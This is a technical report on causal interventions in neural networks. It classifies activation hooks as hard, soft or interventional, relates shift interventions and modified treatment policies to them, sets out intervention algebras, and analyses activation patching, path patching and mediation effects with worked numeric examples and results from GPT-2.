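Researchers often edit activations with a hook, a short piece of code that runs at a chosen point in the network and returns the value to use from there on. One can usually classify the intervention by reading the hook. The intervention is hard if the hook returns a stored value, soft if it computes the value from upstream variables, and an interventional if it uses the value it is replacing.

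| What the hook returns for h1 | Type |
|---|---|
| 3 | hard |
| 2 × x2 | soft |
| old h1 + 5 | interventional |
| 0 × old h1 + 3 | hard |
| x1 + x2 + 5, typed out by the researcher | soft |
| the network's own function for h1, run again, plus 5 | interventional |

The last three rows are harder to classify. Multiplying the old value by 0 removes its effect, so the result is a constant even though the old value appears in the code. Typing out x1 + x2 + 5 copies the old mechanism by hand, and the copy won't change if the network does. Code that calls the network's own function gives a mechanism that changes with the weights, so it is an interventional even if it never uses the old value of h1. Rules that run the old mechanism on altered inputs or rewrite its weights are also interventionals.

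An intervention that sets a variable to a stored value is hard only if that value is the same for every input. If the code looks up a separate stored value for each prompt, the value is a function of the input, so the intervention is soft.

The "old value" also has to come from the current run. Suppose a researcher sets x2 to 0 on the base input and adds 5 to h1. The old mechanism now gives 3, so h1 is 8 and y = 8 + 2 × 3 = 14. If the hook instead adds 5 to a stored value, the 4 that h1 took on the same input in an unmodified run, h1 is 9 and y is 15.

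As before, whether an edit is a hard intervention or an interventional also depends on the choice of variables. If h1 and h2 are separate variables, h1 := 3 is a hard intervention. But if the layer is one variable with the vector (h1, h2) as its value, the same code replaces the first number with 3 and keeps the second. That rule needs the old vector, so the edit is an interventional.

### Shift interventions

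Statisticians have used rules like "add 5" for a long time under the name of shift interventions. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) gives the equations for a linear model, in which each variable X_j is a weighted sum of other variables plus a noise term ε_j. A shift intervention keeps the sum and adds a value Z_j to it, instead of replacing it:

- do-intervention: X_j = Z_j
- shift intervention: X_j = (weighted sum of the other variables) + ε_j + Z_j

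In both cases Z_j can be fixed or random. The same work mentions a biological use, in which an enhancer or inhibitor changes the amount of messenger RNA in a cell. If the enhancer multiplies the concentration by a fixed factor, it shifts the log concentration by a constant. *PerturbPFN* (2026), which models the effects of drugs, also uses additive shifts, under which a targeted variable still depends on its parents.

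Because shifts leave the arrows in place, their effects in a linear model add up. On the base input of the example network, adding 1 to x1 raises y by 3, and adding 5 to h1 raises y by 5. Doing both raises y by 8, from 8 to 16. Hard interventions don't combine this way. Setting x1 to 4 raises y by 3 and setting h1 to 9 raises y by 5, but doing both gives 15 instead of 16, because x1 can no longer affect y through h1.

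The general version uses the matrix (I − B)⁻¹, where B contains the weights between the variables. Multiplying it by a list of shifts gives their combined effect on every variable. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses this matrix to model effort, but notes that it is wrong for hard interventions, which require a new matrix built after removing the arrows into the targets. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) prefers shifts because every intervention can influence the outcome at the same time without blocking the others.

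### Modified treatment policies

Biostatisticians reached a more general version of the idea by studying treatments that nobody could realistically set to a constant. In *Estimation of the effect of interventions that modify the received treatment*, Haneuse and Rotnitzky (2013) studied how the length of lung cancer surgery affects the risk of complications. Suppose operations in some group of patients take between 50 and 120 minutes. A hard intervention would make every operation last, say, 100 minutes. It is difficult to think of anything a hospital could do to lengthen the short operations and shorten the long ones to that figure.

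Haneuse and Rotnitzky instead consider what would happen if each operation were slightly shorter. They write the new duration as q(A, L), where A is the actual duration and L is the patient's characteristics recorded before treatment, and call q a modified treatment policy. The simplest one is A − 5, which a hospital might approximate if its surgeons stitched faster. Some surgeons may already be working as fast as they can, so the reduction might have to depend on L as well.

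They contrast this with an ordinary treatment rule, q(L), which assigns a treatment based on the patient's characteristics alone. In this report's terms, q(L) is a soft intervention and q(A, L) is an interventional that changes the mechanism's output. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* mentions another name for modified treatment policies, "interventions that depend on the natural value of treatment", where the natural value is the treatment the patient would have received without the intervention.

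To estimate the effect of A − 5 from hospital records, one finds, for each patient, the average outcome among patients with the same characteristics whose operations were 5 minutes shorter. The mean of these averages is the predicted complication rate under the policy. If m(a, l) is the average outcome for duration a and characteristics l, the prediction is the average of m(q(a, l), l) over all patients.

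This requires that patients with the same characteristics whose operations took a and q(a, l) minutes would have had the same distribution of outcomes if all their operations had taken q(a, l) minutes. It also requires that patients with the shorter duration exist, which fails for the shortest operations in each group. One of Haneuse and Rotnitzky's solutions is to leave those operations unchanged.

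No trial could test A − 5 directly, because a surgeon can't make an operation 5 minutes shorter than its natural length without knowing that length, and nobody knows it until the operation is over. Haneuse and Rotnitzky still think the calculation is useful, because a promising result would justify a trial of something feasible, such as training in stitching or a checklist before surgery. Other modified treatment policies can be carried out directly. Haneuse and Rotnitzky cite earlier work on one such policy, under which people who would exercise for less than 30 minutes a day exercise for 30, and everyone else carries on as before.

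In a neural network, the forward pass computes h1 before any later part of the network uses it. A hook can therefore read the natural value, subtract 5 and pass on the result. This takes one line of code, although the same kind of policy is only a thought experiment in a hospital.

### Why some authors call these interventions soft

Many authors class shifts as soft because they define a soft intervention as one that leaves the arrows into the target in place. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) does so, and gives gene silencing as a biological example of a soft intervention and a complete gene knockout as an example of a hard one. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) follows Eberhardt and Scheines's use of "soft" and gives the shift as its example.

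In *SCOUT*, Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri (2026) use the same definition for a method that learns causal diagrams from experiments. They distinguish three soft interventions, which shift the noise term, rescale it, or change the mechanism's parameters. The first two change an input to the mechanism, and the third changes the function itself. All three start from the old mechanism, so they are interventionals in Geiger and colleagues' sense. The models in *SCOUT* can contain cycles, so each must be assumed to still have exactly one solution after each intervention.

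An intervention can keep every arrow into a variable without using the variable's old mechanism. For example, the replacement h1 := x1 + 3 × x2 keeps both arrows into h1, but a researcher can write it without knowing what h1 computed before. An intervention can also use the old mechanism and still remove an arrow, as when h1's old mechanism is run with 0 in place of x2, which removes the arrow from x2 to h1.

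de Aguas and Jullum have a different reason for counting modified treatment policies and shifts among soft interventions. They define a soft intervention as a replacement of the mechanism, but let the new mechanism use the target's original noise term. *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025) does the same. In the surgery example, the noise stands for everything besides the recorded characteristics that affects how long an operation takes. A function that has both can work out the natural duration and subtract 5.

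Without the noise term, the new mechanism could only draw a duration at random from a shifted distribution. Haneuse and Rotnitzky discuss an earlier proposal of this kind by Díaz Muñoz and van der Laan. If natural durations are spread evenly between 50 and 120 minutes, it would assign each patient a random duration between 45 and 115, so a patient whose operation would have taken 50 minutes might get 110. The formula for the average outcome is the same as for A − 5, so the average can't be used to distinguish the two policies, even though they change individual patients' durations very differently.

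The first derivation shows why De Aguas and Jullum's usage is consistent with Geiger and colleagues'. On one fixed model, a shift or a modified treatment policy is equivalent to some soft intervention, and a statistician usually studies one population with one way of assigning treatment. The shift or policy still differs in practice from its equivalent soft intervention, because the statistician seldom knows the old mechanism. It is easy to specify "5 minutes shorter", but writing out the equivalent soft intervention would require a complete account of what determines an operation's length.

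The distinction also matters when treatment assignment changes. Haneuse and Rotnitzky point out that the effect of a modified treatment policy depends on how likely patients currently are to receive each treatment, unlike the effect of a rule based only on their characteristics. Suppose a second hospital takes 20 minutes longer over the same operations. "5 minutes shorter" would still take 5 minutes off each operation there, while the soft intervention that matched it at the first hospital would take off 25.

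## What happens when interventions are combined

A researcher who intervenes on a network more than once needs to know whether the order matters and whether a later change undoes an earlier one. Hard interventions on different variables can be applied in any order, and when two of them set the same variable, the later one replaces the earlier. Geiger and colleagues define an intervention algebra as a set of interventions that combine in the way hard interventions do. Soft interventions on single variables meet this definition, but many interventionals don't.

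### Order and overwriting

Hard interventions on different variables commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. In the example network, setting h1 to 3 and h2 to 0 gives an output of 3 + 2 × 0 = 3, whichever is set first.

If the researcher sets h1 to 3 and then to 6, the new constant replaces the old one, so the result is the same as setting h1 to 6 alone. This property is called overwriting, or left-annihilativity in the literature.

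The order of interventions is the order in which the researcher edits the model. The forward pass runs once, after all the edits, so hard interventions commute even if one target is upstream of the other. On the base input, (3, 1), setting x1 to 5 and h1 to 3 gives h2 = 4 and y = 11 in either order.

In this report, as in Geiger and colleagues' work, x ∘ y means doing x first and then y. The rule that the later intervention overwrites the earlier one is therefore x ∘ y = y. In many textbooks, ∘ is read from right to left, which would make the same rule x ∘ y = x.

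Two interventions can share some targets but not others. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) combine such interventions one variable at a time. If the later intervention targets a variable, the variable takes the mechanism that intervention assigns. If only the earlier intervention targets it, the earlier mechanism stays. Variables that neither intervention targets keep their original mechanisms.

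Suppose P sets h1 to 3 and h2 to 0, and Q sets h1 to 5. Doing P and then Q gives h1 = 5, h2 = 0 and y = 5. Doing Q and then P gives y = 3. So P and Q don't commute, and Q doesn't fully overwrite P, because h2 stays at 0. The commuting and overwriting laws both hold once P is split into its two single-variable parts, which is why Geiger and colleagues state them for one variable at a time.

### The normal form of a sequence

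The two laws are enough to simplify any sequence of hard interventions on single variables. Take these four steps:

h2 := 0, h1 := 3, h2 := 5, h1 := 6

Dropping every step that has a later step on the same variable leaves h2 := 5, h1 := 6. Sorting the remaining steps into a fixed order of the variables, such as h1 before h2, produces h1 := 6, h2 := 5, which gives y = 16. Geiger and colleagues call this reduced, sorted sequence the normal form.

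We can drop h2 := 0 even though h1 := 3 comes between it and h2 := 5. Because h2 := 0 and h1 := 3 commute, we can swap them, and then h2 := 5 directly follows h2 := 0 and overwrites it.

Geiger and colleagues prove that the two laws can turn one sequence into another exactly when both have the same normal form. A normal form contains at most one step for each variable, so a thousand hard interventions on h1 and h2 reduce to at most two. The normal form is then a list of variables with one value each, which is the partial setting that defines a hard intervention.

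### Why soft interventions on single variables qualify

Theorem 20 of Geiger and colleagues shows that the two laws fully determine how hard interventions combine. It considers finite sequences of arbitrary symbols that are sorted into classes. Two sequences count as the same if one can be turned into the other by swapping neighboring symbols from different classes and dropping a symbol when the next one is from the same class. The theorem states that these sequences form an intervention algebra when they are combined by writing one after another.

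The proof reads each class as a variable and the symbols in it as that variable's possible values. A sequence of symbols then becomes a sequence of hard interventions. Three things need checking:

- Sequences with the same normal form give the same hard intervention, because hard interventions obey both laws.
- Sequences with different normal forms give different hard interventions, because there is some variable that they set to different values or that only one of them sets.
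- Every hard intervention on finitely many variables comes from some sequence.

Writing one sequence of symbols after another also matches doing one set of interventions after another, so the two systems have the same structure. Geiger and colleagues point out that assigning values to named variables, as a computer program does, follows the same laws, so the symbols don't have to come from causal models.

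By Theorem 21, any set of soft interventions that each target one variable, together with all their combinations, forms an intervention algebra. Overwriting holds because a soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a function that doesn't depend on the existing one, so it discards any earlier intervention on that variable. Commutativity holds because replacing one variable's mechanism doesn't change the mechanisms of other variables.

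Interventions that replace the functions of different variables can be applied in either order, even when one of the new functions depends on the other target. On the base input, h1 := 2 × x2 and x2 := 0 give h1 = 0, h2 = 3 and y = 6 in either order. The proof treats whole functions as values by replacing h1 with a new variable whose possible values are functions such as "3", "2 × x2" and "x1 + 3 × x2". Choosing a soft intervention on h1 then amounts to setting this new variable.

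The laws are about models, though, so they can hold even when a model has no unique solution. On the base input, h1 := h2 alone gives y = 6, and h2 := h1 alone gives y = 12. Applying both in either order produces the same model, but that model only requires h1 and h2 to be equal, so it has infinitely many solutions. Checking each intervention separately would miss this cycle, so a check for cycles has to cover the whole combination.

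### Where interventionals fail

Saulus and colleagues note that hard and soft interventions always fit into an intervention algebra, while interventionals "require more care". Geiger and colleagues give negation as a counterexample. If the second negation overwrote the first, negating twice would have the same effect as negating once, but two negations cancel out.

Adding 5 also fails. The table gives the results for the base input, where h1 is 4 and y is 8 without intervention.

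| Sequence | h1 | y |
|---|---|---|
| add 5 | 9 | 13 |
| add 5, then add 5 | 14 | 18 |
| add 5, then h1 := 3 | 3 | 7 |
| h1 := 3, then add 5 | 8 | 12 |

Setting h1 to 3 overwrites the addition, because a hard intervention ignores whatever was there before. Adding 5 doesn't overwrite the 3.

The same problem affects every interventional whose output depends on the old mechanism. Suppose an interventional J on h1 overwrites h1 := 3, meaning that h1 := 3 followed by J has the same result as J alone in every network. After h1 := 3, the old mechanism is always the constant 3, so J always returns the same function. J alone must therefore return that function whatever the old mechanism was, which makes J a soft intervention.

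Commutativity holds more often. An interventional that targets one variable depends on and changes only that variable's mechanism, so it commutes with an interventional on a different variable. Adding 5 to h1 and doubling h2 gives y = 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 in either order. When an interventional targets several variables, the order can matter. Swapping the mechanisms of h1 and h2 and then adding 5 to h1 gives y = 15. Adding 5 first gives y = 20, because the swap then moves the extra 5 to h2 along with the mechanism.

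### Shifts form a group

Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, study interventions that replace an old mechanism f with a × f + b. If a is 1, this is a shift, and if b is 0, it is a scaling. If a is 0, the old mechanism disappears and the result is a hard intervention. Doing one of these with numbers a1 and b1, and then another with a2 and b2, gives

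a2 × (a1 × f + b1) + b2 = (a2 × a1) × f + (a2 × b1 + b2)

This has the same form as before, so any finite sequence of such interventions on a variable is equivalent to a single one.

For two shifts, a1 and a2 are both 1, and the formula becomes f + b1 + b2. The order doesn't matter, adding 0 changes nothing, and adding −5 undoes adding 5. The shifts on a variable therefore form a group, which is a set with an associative way of combining its elements, an element that changes nothing, and, for every element, one that undoes it.

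A group can't be an intervention algebra unless doing nothing is its only element. In an intervention algebra, doing x twice is the same as doing x once. In a group, we can undo x once on each side of that equation, so x must be the same as doing nothing. Negation and doing nothing form a group, so they don't form an intervention algebra.

Hard interventions are at the opposite extreme, because no later intervention on the same mechanism can recover what they discard. In *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems*, Besserve and Schölkopf (2021) use Lie groups, whose elements vary smoothly, so that a computer can find good policies for a sustainable economy by gradually adjusting the strength of interventions. One of their interventions multiplies the equation for an industry's output by a positive number, representing a tax or rule that changes demand for its products. The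 number can't be 0, because no further multiplication could restore the original equation.

Scalings commute with each other but generally not with shifts. Doubling h1 on the base input and then adding 5 gives h1 = 13 and y = 17, while adding 5 first and then doubling gives h1 = 18 and y = 22.

The order of interventions can matter for policy. In an example from Saha and colleagues, consumption is C = 0.5 × I + 1 and income is I = 0.4 × C + 0.5, leaving out random shocks. Their hypothetical reform multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and then adds a supplement of 1, which raises income from about 1.13 to 2.05. If the supplement were added first, the scaling would reduce it to 0.8, and income would be about 1.81.

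Consumption and income depend on each other in this model, and because of this cycle, combining interventions can also leave the model without a solution. Multiplying the income mechanism by 2 gives an income of 3, and multiplying it by 2.5 gives 4.5. Doing both multiplies it by 5, and the equations then reduce to I = I + 4.5, which is impossible. Saha and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the original model is a contraction and each scaling factor is between −1 and 1. A model is a contraction if applying its mechanisms to any two sets of values shrinks the distance between them by at least some fixed proportion. The product of the scaling factors is also between −1 and 1, so the result covers sequences of interventions of any length.

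### Masking

An intervention can also hide the effect of an intervention on another variable, which is called masking. On the base input, setting x1 to 4 raises y from 8 to 11. If the researcher also sets h1 to 3 and h2 to 0, y is 3 whatever the value of x1.

Masking differs from overwriting because the intervention on x1 is still in the normal form and x1 is still 4. However, the variables between x1 and the output no longer respond to it. Masking depends on where the targets are in the network, so changing the order of the edits doesn't remove it.

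*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* warns that masking becomes more likely as the number of variables grows. For example, suppose ten variables form a chain in which each affects only the next, and the last affects the outcome. If a researcher sets five of them to constants, only the one closest to the outcome can influence it. If the researcher shifts the five instead, the arrows stay in place, so all five can influence the outcome.

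The same work gives the physical example of a row of masses connected by springs. Pushing a mass is a soft intervention in the sense that it leaves the arrows in place, because the springs and the mass's earlier motion still affect it. The final horizontal speed of the center of mass depends on the sum of all the horizontal pushes. Holding some masses at fixed positions would prevent them from passing on the effects of pushes on other masses.

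Masking also explains why a single experiment with simultaneous structural interventions isn't enough to find every arrow. Eberhardt and Scheines note that randomizing several variables at once removes every arrow between them, so an experiment that randomized every variable would reveal none of the arrows.

Shifts aren't always better when many interventions are applied at once, because their effects can cancel. If a researcher raises h1 by 2 and lowers h2 by 1, y stays at 8. A researcher who tried only that combination might conclude that neither activation affects y. Masking can also be useful. If the researcher holds h1 at 4 and adds 1 to x1, y rises by 2 instead of 3, which shows how much of the effect goes through h2.

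Shifts also commute, but their effects don't necessarily add up. Suppose the output were h1 × h2, which is 8 on the base input. Adding 5 to h1 would raise it by 10, and adding 1 to h2 would raise it by 4. Doing both, in either order, would raise it by 19 rather than 14. Similarly, the effects of the vectors that researchers add to activations in steering may not add up when the vectors are combined.

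### Setting one digit of a number

Some interventionals do behave like hard interventions. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a variable whose value is a whole number, and interventionals that set one of its decimal digits. Setting the tens digit to 9 turns 374 into 394 and 512 into 592. In general, if F is the old mechanism and p is the position of the digit, counting the units digit as position 0, then the new mechanism is

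F − (digit of F at position p) × 10^p + q × 10^p

where q is the new digit. For 374, this is 374 − 70 + 90 = 394.

A rule that sets one digit of a number uses the old number to keep the other digits, so it isn't a soft intervention. Yet setting the tens digit to 2 and then to 9 has the same result as setting it to 9 alone. Changes to different digits also commute: setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 1 turns 374 into 391 in either order. These interventionals therefore form an intervention algebra, and they correspond exactly to hard interventions on a different set of variables, one for each digit.

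Setting the whole number to 512 and then the tens digit to 9 gives 592. For numbers of at most three digits, setting the whole number means setting three digit variables, and the second step overwrites only one of them. This is the same partial overlap as with P and Q, so it doesn't contradict the earlier argument that a genuine interventional can't overwrite a hard intervention on its own variable.

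Addition doesn't fit this algebra. Adding 30 to 374 gives 404, which changes two digits at once, and adding 30 again changes the number to 434.

### Deciding what counts as a separate part

The digit example suggests how a researcher can use the two laws to test whether a set of edits picks out separable parts of a system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe an intervention algebra as modular, roughly meaning that a researcher can perform one intervention without disturbing the results of others. "Results" here has to mean the values of the parts the researcher has set, because one intervention can still mask another's effect on the output.

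One kind of edit to the example network's hidden activations sets h1 and leaves h2 unchanged. Another sets the sum h1 + h2 by changing both activations by the same amount. When either kind is repeated, the later edit overwrites the earlier one. On the base input, h1 and h2 are 4 and 2. Setting h1 to 3 and then the sum to 10 gives 5.5 and 4.5. In the reverse order, setting the sum to 10 gives 6 and 4, and then setting h1 to 3 gives 3 and 4, which lowers the sum to 7. The two kinds of edit don't commute, and the later one doesn't overwrite the earlier one, so h1 and the sum aren't separate parts in this sense.

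Interventions on the sum of two activations, h1 + h2, and on their difference, h1 − h2, give the same result in either order if the researcher sets the sum by shifting both activations by the same amount and sets the difference by moving them equally in opposite directions. For example, setting the sum to 10 and the difference to 0 makes both activations 5, whichever is set first.

Geiger and colleagues define the modular features of a neural network as variables that form an intervention algebra and can be reached by a change of coordinates, which is a one-to-one re-description of the network's variables. Individual activations qualify, as do larger components and directions at right angles to each other. Because a neuron often helps represent several concepts, researchers need a definition of "part" that isn't tied to single neurons.

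Geiger and colleagues' framework also uses the algebra to test whether a simple algorithm describes a network. A researcher pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm and checks whether each pair has matching results. The interventions on each side must form an intervention algebra, and the pairing must preserve containment. An intervention y contains x if doing x after y changes nothing. For example, P sets h1 to 3, so it contains h1 := 3 but not h1 := 5.

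Saulus and colleagues try to learn a simple model from measurements of a detailed one. Holding one detailed variable constant changes only part of a mechanism in the simple model, so the corresponding intervention there is an interventional. Like earlier definitions, theirs requires an ordering of the interventions on each model and a pairing that preserves it, but not an intervention algebra. Two models can therefore be compared without an algebra, but I think requiring one is worthwhile when the aim is to say what the parts of a network are.

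Even then, the algebra doesn't determine a single correct set of parts. The number 374 can be split into binary digits as well as decimal ones, and setting binary digits also obeys both laws. But order can matter when the two kinds of setting are combined. Setting the last decimal digit of 374 to 5 and then the last binary digit to 0 gives 374, while the reverse order gives 375. Geiger and colleagues treat the usefulness of any particular decomposition as a hypothesis that experiments on the network can refute.

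## Patching whole activations and connections

Researchers use patching to find out which parts of a network carry the difference between two inputs. In the example network, patching h1 takes four steps:

1. Run the source input, (1, 2), and store the value of h1, which is 3.
2. Run the base input, (3, 1), as far as h1, which would normally be 4.
3. Overwrite the 4 with the stored 3 and let the run continue.
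4. Compare the output with the unpatched one.

Patching h1 lowers the output from 8 to 7. Patching h2 alone replaces 2 with −1 and lowers the output from 8 to 2. The network's output on the source input is 1, so h2 accounts for 6 points of the 7-point difference between the two outputs, and h1 accounts for 1. In a language model, the inputs are prompts, and the output is often a logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the correct next word minus its score for a competing word.

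### Why a patch is a hard intervention

Geiger and colleagues call the operation an interchange intervention and state it formally in their Definition 44. It takes a model M, source inputs s1 to sk, and sets of target variables X1 to Xk that don't overlap or include any input variables:

IntInv(M, ⟨s1, …, sk⟩, ⟨X1, …, Xk⟩) = for each j, the values of Xj in the solution of M on sj, all collected into one partial setting

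On input (1, 2), the solution of the example network is x1 = 1, x2 = 2, h1 = 3, h2 = −1 and y = 1. Keeping only the value of h1 gives the partial setting {h1 = 3}, which is by definition a hard intervention. A patch can also combine values from different source inputs. Taking h1 from (1, 2) and h2 from (2, 2) gives {h1 = 3, h2 = 0}, so the output is 3 on every base input.

The base input doesn't appear in the definition. Once the source run has finished, 3 is a fixed number that the researcher can use on any base input.

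The number depends on the network, since the same source gives 4 in the retrained network, where h1 is 2 × x1 + x2. The instruction "give h1 the value it takes on (1, 2)" is therefore an interventional if it is meant for any network, because it evaluates the old mechanism on a fixed input and returns the result as a constant. Definition 44 describes the intervention after the source run has turned that instruction into a number. The difference matters if someone patches h1 twice. A second stored number overwrites the first. But if the researcher runs the second source on the already patched network, h1 is still 3, so the second patch changes nothing.

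### When every input has its own source

Experiments usually take the source for each base prompt from an altered copy of that prompt, such as the same sentence with two names swapped, rather than use one source throughout. Suppose a researcher alters each input to the example network by swapping x1 and x2, and then patches h2. For the base input (3, 1), the source is (1, 3), so h2 becomes −2 and the output falls from 8 to 0. For the base input (1, 2), the source is (2, 1), so h2 becomes 1 and the output rises from 1 to 5. Each run is a hard intervention that sets h2 to a constant, but the constant differs between runs because it depends on the base input.

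The same rule gives the patched value in both runs. Let c(b) be the altered copy of base input b, and let G(s) be the target's value when the unmodified network runs on s. The patched value on b is then G(c(b)), which depends only on the network's input. Replacing the target's mechanism with this function, which is h2 := x2 − x1 in the example, gives the right patched value for every pair in the dataset, so the rule over the whole dataset is a soft intervention. It is hard only if every source gives the same value. It can't create a cycle, because the new mechanism depends only on input variables.

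This argument holds only if each base input has one source. If the researcher draws the source at random, the new mechanism also depends on a random number, and the patch is a stochastic intervention. If the rule is meant to apply to other networks too, it is an interventional, because G changes with the weights.

Published results are usually averages over many pairs, so they describe the soft intervention even though each run used a hard one. The average can hide opposite effects on different inputs. In the swapping example, the output falls by 8 on one input and rises by 4 on the other, which averages to a fall of 2.

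Authors also use "activation patching" for different operations. Geiger and colleagues note that some papers use the term only for interchange interventions, others also use it for ablations, and at least one includes arbitrary transformations that are closer to steering. They propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, and this report follows that usage.

### Patching one connection

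An ordinary patch changes what every later part of the network receives. If component A affects component C, ordinary patching can't show whether A feeds C directly or only through some B in between. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and leaving this question to path patching, which changes what a single later component receives. *APP* (2025), which presents a faster version of path patching, uses the name loosely and describes the basic method as replacing the activations of individual components, which is ordinary patching.

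The example network is too shallow to show the difference, so let us add a branch with a second output, z:

- m = 2 × h1
- r = h1 + m
- z = h1 + r

On the base input, h1 is 4, m is 8, r is 12 and z is 16. Patching h1 to 3 lowers z to 12. To patch only the connection from h1 to r, a researcher makes h1 the sender and r the receiver, and freezes m:

1. Run the base input with h1 set to 3 and m frozen at 8, and store r, which is 11.
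2. Run the base input again with h1 back at 4 and r set to 11. The output z is 15.

The direct connection therefore accounts for 1 of the 4 points. If m were not frozen, the change would also reach r through m, so the stored value of r would be 9 and z would be 13.

Geiger and colleagues treat this as a recursive interchange intervention, which takes its value from a run that is itself patched. The inner patch is {h1 = 3, m = 8}, with h1 from the source and m from the base. Running the base input under that patch gives r = 11, so the final intervention is {r = 11}. This intervention is again hard, but its constant depends on the base input because m does. With the base input (0, 1), m is 2, and the same source gives r = 5. Path patching is therefore soft across base inputs, even when the source is fixed.

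*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The senders were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The method froze all other heads but recomputed the MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately. A "direct" connection between two heads could therefore still pass through an MLP.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes a method that first copies every shared part of the network, so that each component that uses it has its own copy. In the example, z becomes h1a + h1b + 2 × h1c, with one copy of h1 for each path to the output. Setting only h1b to 3 gives 15, as before. Path patching is thus a hard intervention on this unfolded network. The paper also shows that the resulting output matches a deterministic version of what Pearl called a path-specific effect.

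### Cutting a connection

A researcher can also leave r's mechanism in place and change what it reads. If F is the old mechanism of r, the new one is

I⟨F⟩(h1, m) = F(3, m)

Geiger and colleagues use the general version of this formula to remove connections from a network. The new mechanism calls the old one with fixed values for the cut connections and current values for the rest, so it is an interventional. On the base input it gives r = 3 + 8 = 11 and z = 15, the same as the path patch.

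The two agree because, as shown earlier, any such intervention matches a hard one on a single input. Path patching calculates the constant for that hard intervention. This works only if the researcher freezes every variable between the sender and the receiver.

The two methods give different results when the researcher also changes something else. If the researcher sets m to 0, the network with the cut connection gives r = 3 and z = 7. With the stored value, r stays at 11 and z at 15, because r no longer depends on m.

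Cutting a connection doesn't obey the overwriting law either. If a researcher cuts the connection from h1 to r by replacing h1 with 3 in r's equation, a second cut with the value 5 has no effect, because r no longer depends on h1. Giving the connection its own variable e, which copies h1, and letting r = e + m restores the law. Setting e to 3 is then a hard intervention, and setting e to 5 afterward overwrites the 3.

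*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines path patching as replacing the value carried by one connection and measuring the change in a score. It also describes ACDC, a search algorithm that repeats this operation across a whole network. ACDC works backwards from the output, drops each connection whose effect is below a threshold, and examines what lies upstream of the others. The remaining connections form a circuit, a part of the network meant to explain some behavior. *APP* warns that circuits found this way can be noisy and may omit components that make the model's answer worse.

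### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis asks how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third, called the mediator. Let a be the base input, a′ the source input and C the component a researcher patches. Y(a, C(a′)) is the output on the base input when C has its source value. Geiger and colleagues define three effects with patches, which in this notation are:

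- total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)
- indirect effect through C = Y(a) − Y(a, C(a′))
- direct effect = Y(a) − Y(a′, C(a))

The table gives the four runs needed when the component is h1. It includes the usual output and the alternative output h1 × h2.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h1 + 2 × h2 | h1 × h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Base input, h1 from source | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Source input, h1 from base | 4 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
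| Source input | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

For the usual output, the indirect effect of 1 and the direct effect of 6 sum to the total effect of 7. For the product, the indirect effect is 2 and the direct effect is 12, so their sum is 14, which is 3 more than the total effect of 11.

### The interaction inside the indirect effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain where such a discrepancy comes from. They distinguish noising, which puts the source value into the base run, from denoising, which puts the base value into the source run. Noising measures the indirect effect as defined above. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect:

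PIE = Y(a′, C(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting this from the noising result leaves the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a, C(a′)) − Y(a′, C(a)) + Y(a′)

So noising measures PIE + INT. In the product example, PIE is −4 − (−3) = −1 and INT is 8 − 6 + 4 − 3 = 3, for a total of 2. Giving h1 its base value raises the output by 2 when h2 has its base value, and lowers it by 1 when h2 has its source value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising result the natural indirect effect (NIE). Pearl originally used that name for what they call the PIE, so older papers are easy to misread.

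The same thing can happen to every component of a transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), writes each update of the residual stream as its old value plus a block's output. The old value bypasses whatever a researcher patches, so later nonlinear steps combine the patched output with a stream that still reflects the other input.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a formula for the size of the interaction:

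INT = δ_Cᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_C is the difference in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the difference in everything that bypasses it. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output, averaged over the region between the four runs. In the product example, the differences are 1 and 3 and the relevant second derivative is 1, so INT is 3. The interaction is zero if either difference is zero or the later computation is linear apart from an added constant.

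The result therefore depends on how similar the two prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE. The rank correlation was 0.996 when the source prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. They also tested indirect object identification, where each prompt mentions two people and then repeats the name of the one who gives something away, and the model must complete the sentence with the other name. With source prompts that repeated no name, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

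The task is useful for testing because *Interpretability in the Wild* had already identified the roles of 26 heads, partly by disabling whole groups of them at once. One of its Name Mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, has the highest PIE of all 144 heads, at 2.575. Its INT is −2.281, so its NIE is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

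Ranking by PIE instead can miss heads that contribute to the task. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name are all in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them is in the top 26 by PIE. Their output matters only when other heads use it, so restoring one of them alone in a run on the source prompt has almost no effect.

Choosing more similar prompts doesn't solve this either. If the source prompt only swaps the names, the interaction nearly vanishes, but all four induction heads, which are among those nine, drop out of the top 26 by NIE. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to remove it. In GPT-2 small, its sign and size are largely consistent within each group of heads. That is encouraging, but the groups were already known, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect INT to be harder to interpret in networks whose components have less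 distinct roles.

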